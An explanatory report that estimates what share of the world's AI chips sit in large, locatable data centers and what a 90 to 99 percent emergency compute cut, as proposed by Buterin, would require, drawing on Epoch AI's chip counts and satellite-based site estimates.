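# How much of the world's AI compute sits in large, identifiable data centers

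## What a 90 percent cut in AI compute would require

Companies train and run AI systems on specialized processors called AI accelerators or AI chips. They keep thousands of these chips together in data centers, which provide the heavy power supply and cooling the chips need. "Compute" usually means the total computing capacity of a set of these chips. The most capable AI systems need an enormous amount of compute, so several proposals for slowing AI development in an emergency target the hardware. These proposals rely on someone being able to find most of the world's AI chips and switch them off. Whether that is possible depends on where the chips are, who owns them and which governments have authority over the owners.

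### Buterin's proposal

The 90 percent figure comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) asked what regulation he would support if AI risk were high and the dangerous systems were perhaps five years away. His first answer was legal liability for the people who use, deploy and build AI. If liability seemed too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut available compute worldwide by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare. He argued that having this capability would do developers little harm until it was used.

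Buterin sketched two ways to get it. Governments could require owners to register their hardware and could verify its location. More ambitiously, manufacturers could build a security chip into every new industrial-scale AI machine. The machine would stop unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could not practically keep one customer running while stopping the rest. Buterin likes this because a shutdown that relies only on legal orders invites exemptions, especially for militaries.

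The signature scheme, though, works only on chips that leave the factory with the lock inside. If every new chip had a lock starting today, total compute doubled every year and nobody retired an old chip, locked chips would make up 90 percent of the total in a little over three years. The total would then have grown tenfold, leaving the old chips with a tenth of it. A 90 percent cut before then has to go through the companies that hold the chips or the buildings that house them.

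Buterin gives a political and a technical reason for cutting 90 to 99 percent of compute rather than all of it. Politically, a target short of 100 percent avoids putting "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops" and avoids forcing small countries to take part. Technically, the quality of AI systems has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology, so a reduction of ten to a hundred times could plausibly decide whether people manage to stop a runaway system. This is a judgment, and he offers no calculation to show that a factor of ten would be enough. He also concedes that the measure is a stopgap, since whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

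Buterin restated the idea in December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centers. Rather than slowing AI development now, he preferred a "pause button" that could remove 90 to 99 percent of computing power if the risks became more acute, according to Basu in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. He also wanted policy to distinguish very large clusters of chips from consumer hardware, ChainCatcher reported in *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

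A ban on new data centers limits growth but leaves existing chips running. A 90 percent cut applies to those existing chips, so it requires far more knowledge of where they are and who holds them. So far, politicians have taken up the ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium bill that would also stop US exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without safeguards, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. New York became the first state with a data center moratorium when its governor imposed one by executive order, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*. Krueger (2026), who wants a pause, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that stopping AI means targeting the chips instead. Buterin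 may have moved a little toward targeting data centers, since Francis (2026) reported in November, in *Crypto Bubble Check*, that he backs slowing the data center race.

According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, one critic called removing 90 to 99 percent of the world's compute a naive idea without military enforcement, which the critic said will not happen. Buterin agreed that the task is daunting but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is hard in some way. Chip counts can show whether a group of governments willing to enforce such a cut would control enough of the hardware for it to matter, but not whether governments would be willing.

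One practical advantage of the cut over a more selective halt is that nobody has to tell dangerous work from harmless work on chips that have no power. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. Its inspectors would have to make that distinction on running chips, which the speaker acknowledges is difficult. The drawbacks of a 90 percent cut are that it also stops a great deal of harmless computing and depends almost entirely on being able to reach the chips.

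### Owners, users and a common unit

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are called hyperscalers because of the scale at which they build data centers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips and their owners, estimates that these five large US companies own most of the world's AI compute. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes CoreWeave as a major one. Governments outside the United States also promote sovereign AI projects for national purposes. A company usually owns the chips in these projects, so an analyst who lists companies and sovereign projects separately can easily count the same hardware twice.

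AI developers often own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rented the vast majority of their compute in early 2026, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI therefore assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer. Sometimes a third party runs the building, and sometimes outside investors own part of the hardware through a joint venture. The effect of a shutdown order depends on which of these parties receives it. A customer can stop its own jobs, but the cloud company can then rent the same chips to someone else. The chips' owner can idle them, as can the building's operator, who controls the power.

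Chips also differ too much in speed for a simple count to be worth much. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, after the H100, a widely used data center chip from Nvidia. To convert a chip into this unit, Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations it can perform per second and divides by the same figure for the H100. ("Dense" means without the shortcut of skipping zeros, which some chips offer.) For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the 16-bit figure stands in. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so:

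1,000,000 TPUv7s × 2.3 = 2.3 million H100e

The size of a cut depends on whether it is measured in chips or in compute. Suppose an owner has a million TPUv7s and a million H100s, which together equal 3.3 million H100e. Switching off either type idles half of the chips, but switching off the H100s removes only 30 percent of the compute, while switching off the TPUs removes 70 percent. If an agreement counted chips, owners could retire their slowest hardware first and comply while cutting compute by less than the agreed percentage.

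H100e is still a rough measure. It is based on peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two sites with equal H100e may train models at quite different speeds. But it puts Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips on one scale, which is necessary for calculating a world total.

That total, the installed stock, is all AI chips delivered and still usable at a given date, and it amounts to millions of H100e. It excludes laptops and gaming machines, which fits Buterin's distinction between industrial and consumer hardware. A 90 percent cut in the installed stock would therefore remove somewhat less than 90 percent of all the hardware that a determined person could use to run an AI model.

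### Large, identified and concentrated

People who say that AI compute is concentrated may mean that most of it sits in very large sites, that outsiders know which sites hold it, or that a few companies own it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while another is false.

Suppose a company has bought chips totaling one million H100e, and its suppliers' accounts reveal the purchase. Researchers have found two of its campuses, which together hold 300,000 H100e. They then know who owns all of the chips, but they know the location of only 30 percent of the compute. The purchase records can't show whether the other 700,000 H100e fill one enormous campus that nobody has spotted or are spread over a hundred ordinary buildings.

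Estimates of who owns AI chips and records of which buildings hold them rely on different evidence. Epoch AI works out ownership mainly from the revenue that chip vendors report, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This method doesn't require knowing where the chips are. Epoch AI catalogues large data centers in a separate project, and in early 2026 the sites listed there still covered only a minority of the estimated world stock. Some of the remaining compute is surely in small facilities, but some may be in large ones that nobody has catalogued yet, so the coverage figure alone doesn't show that most AI chips sit in small facilities.

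The number of sites can differ greatly from the number of owners. Dozens of small companies can rent space for their chips in one very large building that is easy to find, while a single hyperscaler can spread its chips over many mid-sized buildings.

Which of the three matters most depends on how the cut would happen. If a government orders companies to idle their chips and expects them to obey, ownership matters most. Each owner knows where its own hardware is, so the government mainly needs a list of firms. If the government expects some firms to cheat, or wants to convince a rival power that none have, inspectors need to know where the sites are. The size of the sites then determines how much work inspection takes, because a few hundred inspectors can watch a few dozen campuses but not ten thousand server rooms. A pause that looks easy from the ownership figures can therefore still be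 very hard to verify.

### The arithmetic of reach

Reach is the share of the installed stock that a given list of companies or countries could be made to switch off. The size of any cut then follows from a short formula:

size of cut = reach × fraction switched off within that reach

If a shutdown can reach 95 percent of the world's AI compute, a 90 percent cut requires idling 94.7 percent of that reachable compute (0.90 ÷ 0.95). Idling 90 percent of it would cut the world total by only 85.5 percent. If a shutdown can reach 85 percent of the world's compute, idling all of it would cut the total by 85 percent, which is still short of 90.

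| Reach | Share of reachable compute to idle for a 90 percent cut | Share of reachable compute that may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 98% | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| 95% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| 92% | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 100% | none |
| 85% | impossible; the largest cut is 85% | not applicable |

The last column gives the share of the world's stock that can be exempted while still achieving a 90 percent cut. Hospitals, banks and power grids may depend on some of these chips, and armed forces will probably insist on keeping theirs. At 95 percent reach, exemptions can total at most 5 percent of the world's stock. If the military keeps 4 percent and essential services keep 3 percent, the cut falls to 88 percent. Buterin's worry about exemptions matters in practice because exempted chips and those held by countries and companies that refuse to join must together stay within 10 percent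 of the stock.

Any country or company that holds more than a tenth of the world's AI compute can block a 90 percent cut by staying out, even if everyone else switches off every chip they own. Buterin wanted limits to fall on everyone equally and thought it risky for the United States to race ahead and then force China to accept a limit. He kept to that position in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), which objects to plans in which the more careful AI companies speed up to gain a lead. His reasons are mostly ethical and political, but if a rival holds more than 10 percent of the compute, the target also can't be met unless that rival agrees to take part or is compelled to.

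The upper end of Buterin's range is far more demanding. A 99 percent cut leaves only 1 percent of compute to cover all refusals, exemptions and hidden chips, so a measure that reaches 98 percent of compute would fall short even if everyone it reached complied. A cut of less than 90 percent can still be useful. An 85 percent cut leaves 15 percent of compute running, a nearly sevenfold reduction compared with the at least tenfold reduction Buterin wanted. Whether that is enough depends on what the remaining chips could do, which the formula does not cover.

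The cut would also shrink over time if holdouts kept adding chips. If the agreement again reaches 95 percent of compute, 5 percent of the original stock runs outside it, and another 5 percent runs inside it under exemptions. If the holdouts double their chips during the first year, compute equal to 15 percent of the original stock will be running by the end of it, and the cut will have shrunk from 90 to 85 percent. A pause of one or two years therefore has to cover chip deliveries as well as installed chips.

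Shutting down every catalogued data center in early 2026 would have cut the world's AI compute by less than half, because those sites held only a minority of it. A 90 percent cut would also require reaching other chips through their owners, and no public map shows all of those owners' buildings.

To estimate what a 90 percent cut would require, an analyst first counts the world's AI chips, then finds and measures the large sites and works out how much compute is in smaller ones. The analyst then assigns the chips to owners and countries, including China, where the evidence is weakest, and identifies which governments have authority over them. After these steps, the analyst can add up the compute under the authority of a given coalition of governments and check whether it reaches 90 percent of the world total.

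## Counting the world's AI chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but most publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, combines company accounts with press reports and analysts' estimates to work out sales by chip model and quarter since 2022. Adding up those sales gives an estimate of the installed stock. Every claim about a share of the world's compute depends on that total.

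### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sold about two-thirds of the compute, so its numbers matter most. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for data center computing, which came to $102 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits the revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. Price is probably the least certain input, because the estimates come from scattered press and analyst reports, and large customers get discounts.

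Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, shows how much depends on the price. Epoch AI attributes roughly $126 billion of revenue to these chips through October 2025, leaving out the versions made for China:

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips

$126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million chips

A $5,000 disagreement about price therefore moves the count by 800,000 chips.

Later figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the method. They amount to 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips shipped outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million, about 7 percent lower. Huang's slide listed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.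 Treating those as 6 million whole chips would overstate the total by more than 7 million H100e.

AMD reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the AI part before dividing by price. Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, but it buys them from Broadcom, a chip designer that reports its AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs with Broadcom in 2025. To estimate the price, it adds up what each TPU costs to make and applies a profit margin of around 60 percent, which gives about $4,100 for the small v6e and $12,000 for the much faster v7. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on v6e chips, it would have bought 2.9 million of them, equivalent to 2.7 million H100e of compute. The same money would have bought 1 million v7s, or 2.3 million H100e. Not knowing which model Google bought therefore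 makes the chip count very uncertain but affects the compute total fairly little.

Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip was far too high. It used satellite images of Amazon's data centers and guesses about how much of the fleet they held to estimate 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025. In a January 2026 note in its data, Epoch AI was relatively confident that the number exceeded 2 million. About a week later, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI switched to that figure. The correction removed 44 percent of the Trainium2 chips, which matters a great deal when calculating Amazon's share, but it lowered the world total by only about 0.7 million H100e, or 4 percent.

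For Huawei, Epoch AI mostly relies on other analysts, who disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI favors the higher figure, which comes to about 530,000 H100e, or less than 3 percent of the world's stock. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes unit sales in its annual report. Epoch AI excludes the company's small embedded chips and gets about 110,000 AI chips for 2025. Each counts as roughly a quarter of an H100, so Cambricon adds little to the total.

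Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to get error ranges for most vendors. It sets a plausible range for each input, such as the price and the revenue split. A computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the range that contains the central 90 percent of results is the error range. Epoch AI says that most error ranges extend by about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

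Those ranges apply to individual chips and quarters. The world total should be more accurate, because an overestimate for one vendor can cancel an underestimate for another. But errors don't always cancel. For example, a wrong Blackwell price distorts every quarter in which Nvidia sold Blackwells. The ranges also include only the uncertainties the analysts thought of. Still, the Nvidia check and the Trainium correction each moved the total by less than 10 percent, so an error of 10 or 15 percent seems more likely than one of 50 percent.

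### The total and its growth

Epoch AI published its first count of the world's AI chips on January 8, 2026, putting the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That count relied on company accounts that stopped around October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes the rest of the year and puts the amount sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e.

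Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives a figure of roughly 20 million for late 2025, but that figure is a count of chips. The two numbers are close because millions of less powerful older chips happen to offset the more powerful new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 3.4 million Blackwell chips of the two main types accounted for roughly 40 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, although they were about a sixth of the chips.

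Adding up the quarterly estimates from Epoch AI, with the Trainium2 correction, gives the stock in earlier years:

| End of year | Sold since the start of 2022 (H100e) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | not applicable |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 5.6 times |
| 2024 | 6.8 million | 4.3 times |
| 2025 | 20 million | 3 times |

The early growth is somewhat exaggerated, because the count leaves out chips sold before 2022 and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024.

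Epoch AI reports two growth rates from these data, 3.3 times a year since 2022 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both are rates for quarterly sales, although Epoch AI presents the 3.3 figure (90 percent range 2.7 to 4.1), which it fitted to those sales, as growth in total computing capacity. The first rate is higher because it includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. The lower rate is the better guide for projecting the next year or two.

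The stock tripled in 2025, growing a little faster than sales because it was still small compared with companies' purchases that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle toward the same rate.

This also allows a rough estimate for 2026. Companies bought about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 2.5 times a year is about 26 percent a quarter, so:

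5.0 + 6.3 + 7.9 = about 19 million H100e sold in the first three quarters of 2026

The total would then have been close to 40 million H100e at the end of September. This projection could be too high, because Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a finding from November 2026 that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the quarter before. That would be a quarter of the projected sales, which is plausible for a chip that made up 18 percent of the stock in 2025 and whose share has been growing.

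If the projection is about right, half of all the AI compute ever sold reached buyers in the first nine months of 2026. A list of data centers that was complete at the end of 2025 would now cover at most half of the world's AI compute, unless the new chips went into buildings already on the list.

### What belongs in the total

Epoch AI tries to count all the chips that vendors have delivered, including those not yet installed. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia sometimes records a sale when a chip goes to a server manufacturer, well before a cloud company receives it. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if that delay is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two.

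The delay between sale and operation greatly reduces the amount of compute running because the stock grows so fast. It also changes each company's share. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, which was 8.5 percent of the compute sold, 11 percent of the compute running if the delay was one quarter, and 14 percent if it was two.

Chips that have been made but not yet installed could weaken a 90 percent cut in running compute. Suppose 16 million H100e are running and governments switch off 90 percent of them, leaving 1.6 million. Another 4 million H100e are in warehouses or half-built server halls. If their owners install them during the pause, 5.6 million H100e will be running and the cut will have shrunk to 65 percent, even if factories make no new chips. A pause that covers only running chips can therefore fail, so it is safer to use the larger total, which includes uninstalled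 chips, as the denominator.

Epoch AI does not count chips that a vendor has made but not yet sold, even in the larger number. Cambricon produced about 10,000 more chips than it sold in 2025, or 8 percent of its output. Nvidia's inventory could matter more if a pause stopped deliveries and finished chips piled up, although a government could find these chips fairly easily by going to Nvidia.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which inflates its total. AI chips probably last three to six years, so some from 2022 have surely left service. But all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the total would have dropped from 20 million to 18.4 million. Smuggling doesn't affect the total much either, because a smuggled chip has usually already been counted in its vendor's sales, but it does affect which country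 has the chip.

Nobody has counted the AI chips made by Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and startups such as Cerebras and Groq, but Epoch AI thinks that together they likely make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. It says its research on them was fairly shallow and relies partly on a sense that it would have heard about any larger vendor. Meta has said it deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has said little about how many Maia chips it has. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100, but it later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory and probably missed that target.

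Ten percent would be a small error in most contexts. Here it is as large as everything a 90 percent cut can afford to miss. If the uncounted chips really were a tenth of the stock and a coalition could reach 95 percent of the counted chips but none of the others, it would reach:

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of the stock

That isn't enough, even if the coalition switched off every chip it could. The actual situation is probably better, because Meta and Microsoft run their own chips, and any coalition that could order them to idle their Nvidia hardware could order them to idle these chips too. The startups' chips are more worrying because they go to a wider range of customers.

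Gaming cards are the largest group that Epoch AI deliberately excludes. Close to 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue has come from data centers in recent years, and the rest includes gaming, professional graphics and self-driving cars. People run AI models on gaming cards, and some researchers train small models on them, but the cards are poorly suited to large AI jobs. Buterin's proposal also exempts consumer hardware.

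### How much the unit matters

Counting chips or their power use instead of H100e gives different shares. The table below totals Epoch AI's January 2026 data, which run to about October 2025, with Trainium2 lowered to Amazon's figure and Cambricon left out. The power column uses each chip's rated maximum and omits Amazon's older chips, which have no rating in the data.

| Chips designed by | Share of chips | Share of H100e | Share of rated power |
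|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 48% | 66% | 65% |
| Google | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Amazon | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| AMD | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Huawei | 6% | 4% | 6% |

Google presumably owned all of the TPUs sold in this period, so its row roughly shows how counting chips instead of compute would affect a single owner, although it leaves out Google's Nvidia chips. TPUs made up 29 percent of the world's AI chips but only 18 percent of its compute, mainly because Google bought about 2.4 million v5es, a small model with a fifth of an H100's speed. Under an agreement that counted chips, Google could scrap every v5e and get credit for removing 12 percent of the world's AI chips while giving up less than 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

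Power agrees with H100e much better, which is useful because outsiders can often estimate a building's electricity supply. The exception is Huawei, whose share is 50% larger in watts than in H100e because its chips use more power for the same arithmetic. Power also understates growth in compute, since newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, a factor of 9.5, while Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about 17 times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total rated power of the chips in the first count at more than 10 gigawatts, but a data center draws roughly twice its chips' rated power because of its servers, networks and cooling.

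Neither unit measures how much useful work the chips can do. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for China under US export rules, counts as 0.15 H100e. Yet buyers paid about $12,000 for it, roughly half the price of an H100. That is partly because they had few alternatives, but they would probably not have paid so much for a chip only 15 percent as useful as an H100.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap with its Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on how well they run AI models, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. In November 2026, it used the index to estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools) had grown 4.6 times in a year. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6 times.

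Inference capacity has grown faster than 8-bit compute because new chips are better at agentic work than their peak speed suggests. If the stock a year ago is set at 100 units on each measure, and those chips still perform as they did then, new chips have since added 160 units of 8-bit compute and 360 units of inference capacity. The new chips therefore do about 2.25 times as much agentic work per H100e as the old ones.

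That is enough to change which owners can block a cut. An owner with 10 percent of today's H100e, all in chips more than a year old, has less than 6 percent of the inference capacity. An owner with 8 percent of the H100e, all in new chips, has just over 10 percent. If the second owner refuses to take part, the others can still cut total H100e by 90 percent, but they can't cut inference capacity by that much.

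Chip vendors report even larger gaps. NVIDIA says that its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as its H200, a Hopper chip. Peak 8-bit speed and rated power would imply an advantage of only about 1.3 times. NVIDIA is selling the newer product, and its figure is a best case measured with one AI model and one set of speed requirements. The average gain is surely smaller, but the claim agrees with the index on the direction of the gap.

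H100e is still the practical unit for adding up the stock because estimates of chip ownership also use it, including Epoch AI's estimate that the five hyperscalers held 71 percent at the end of 2025. It suits training, which relies heavily on raw arithmetic, better than it suits running agents. If the danger is an AI system running in huge numbers of copies, governments should switch off the newest chips first. In the example above, idling chips less than a year old would remove 62 percent of the H100e but 78 percent of the capacity to run agents.

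## Finding the large sites and measuring them

Chip sales give a world total but not the chips' locations, so outsiders have to find the data centers themselves. Epoch AI has probably made the most thorough public attempt. At the end of November 2026, it listed 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. IT power is the electricity a site can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the list covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

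Even at the top of that interval, switching off every site on the list would cut the world's AI compute by less than 90 percent. The size of the shortfall depends on how well Epoch AI finds sites and estimates what is inside them.

A site on this list can be one building or several. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, if they run AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together. Inspecting a single site can therefore mean visiting many buildings, such as the eight at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

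### How researchers find a site

Epoch AI first learns of most sites from company announcements, news stories, social media posts or other databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only the county, the researchers searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Companies often repeat a design, so each confirmed site makes the next one easier to recognize. The researchers also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

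Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters per pixel, enough to see halls, substations and cleared ground, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of Epoch AI's data. To see individual fans, Epoch AI buys commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better.

A data center can look a lot like a warehouse or a factory from above. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for three things together:

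- **Cooling equipment.** AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually sit outside the building or on its roof. They look like rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in rectangular housings, lined up in a row beside the building.
- **A substation.** Nearly every site connects to the electrical grid eventually, even if it starts out with its own power plant. American substations look like gray slabs covered with boxes and cables. Chinese ones often have a building around them, so only the cables show.

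Local permits give some details that the images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives their number and capacity. It may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so generator capacity is a useful measure of the site's size. But some install much less, increasingly at the largest AI sites, so an analyst who relied on generators alone would underestimate those sites.

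### From cooling equipment to computing power

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment limits how many chips the building can run. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's fans and floor area predict its capacity fairly well. The researchers count the units, estimate the capacity of each and calculate:

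IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole facility's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

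Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts:

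144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, which supports the estimate of cooling capacity but not the estimate of IT power. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, towers of that capacity could support at least 175 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building at only 79 megawatts. Google may have installed spare towers, or some of the seven towers may serve another building, but Epoch AI's description of the site doesn't explain the gap.

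The next step goes from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

This overhead covers the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. It comes to about 1.74 for a recent Nvidia system. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building there at 103 megawatts. If each chip uses about 1,200 watts, which is roughly right for the Blackwell chips at Abilene, and counts as 2.5 H100e, then:

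103,000,000 watts ÷ (1,200 watts × 1.74) = about 49,000 chips

49,000 × 2.5 = about 123,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own figure for the building is 127,000 H100e, based on about 50,000 chips.

Abilene is an easy case because the companies involved have said a lot about it. Outsiders usually don't know which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, Epoch assumes a mix of v6e and v7 TPUs.

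The guess about which chips a building contains can matter more than the measurement of its power. Epoch AI gives all three buildings at Omaha the same IT power, but it estimates 40,000 H100e for the one that opened in April 2024, 48,000 for the one that opened that November and 111,000 for the one that opened in mid-2026. If Google replaced the chips in the oldest building with new ones, its compute could nearly triple without any obvious change in a satellite image.

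Epoch AI has also had to correct such guesses. In November 2026, it cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI made the cut because it concluded that the site held a different mix of chips, including many of Nvidia's weakened H20s.

### How accurate the estimates are

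Epoch AI used six sources to estimate Abilene's power capacity, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates of total facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. In September 2026, an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts between them. Epoch AI notes that this is exactly six times the 103 megawatts of IT power per building that Crusoe, the campus's developer, had reported earlier. Epoch AI had been using about 105 megawatts for IT power and switched to 103 in October. However, both matching figures come from companies involved in the project.

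Few sites have this much evidence. Epoch AI believes that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, a site listed at 100 megawatts has an 80 percent chance of actually having between 71 and 140 megawatts.

That figure warrants a little skepticism. Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI's estimates nearly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where it could find that capacity, and elsewhere they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. But the researchers had adjusted the model using those reference values after seeing larger errors, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment.

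The largest error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size. They might well have missed it if the estimate had been only 50 percent too high.

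Compute is harder to estimate than power because uncertainty about the chips adds to the uncertainty about power. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80 percent of the time for sites that had held the record as the world's largest, and within a factor of 1.5 for the rest. It allowed for an error of three months in the opening dates of the record holders and six months for other sites.

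Researchers often have to estimate opening dates from indirect evidence. Epoch AI judged that Abilene's first building was running in September 2025 partly because cars were neatly parked outside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Oracle had given no date for the last two buildings, which account for 255,000 H100e, a quarter of the site's total. Epoch AI estimated a November 1, 2026 opening for both by assuming that they would take as long to finish as an earlier building had.

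If errors at the 99 individual sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total would probably be off by only about 5 percent. The interval around the 46 percent is far wider. A 15 percent error in the world's chip count, about the size that the checks against Nvidia's and Amazon's own figures suggest, would still only move the result to between 40 and 54 percent. Either Epoch AI trusts its world total less than those checks justify, or it allows for mistakes that affect many sites at once, such as a wrong assumption about overheads or about which chips a company installs.

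### What public reports alone can find

Before Epoch AI turned to satellite images, its database of GPU clusters relied mainly on what companies and the press had published. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built it from automated Google searches, existing lists and company announcements (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). They collected about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time.

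They estimated that this covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found between 20 and 37 percent of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Coverage also varied by company. They located 43 percent of the H100s that Meta had reported, about 5 percent of Google's, and none of the chips that Apple and Tencent had reportedly bought.

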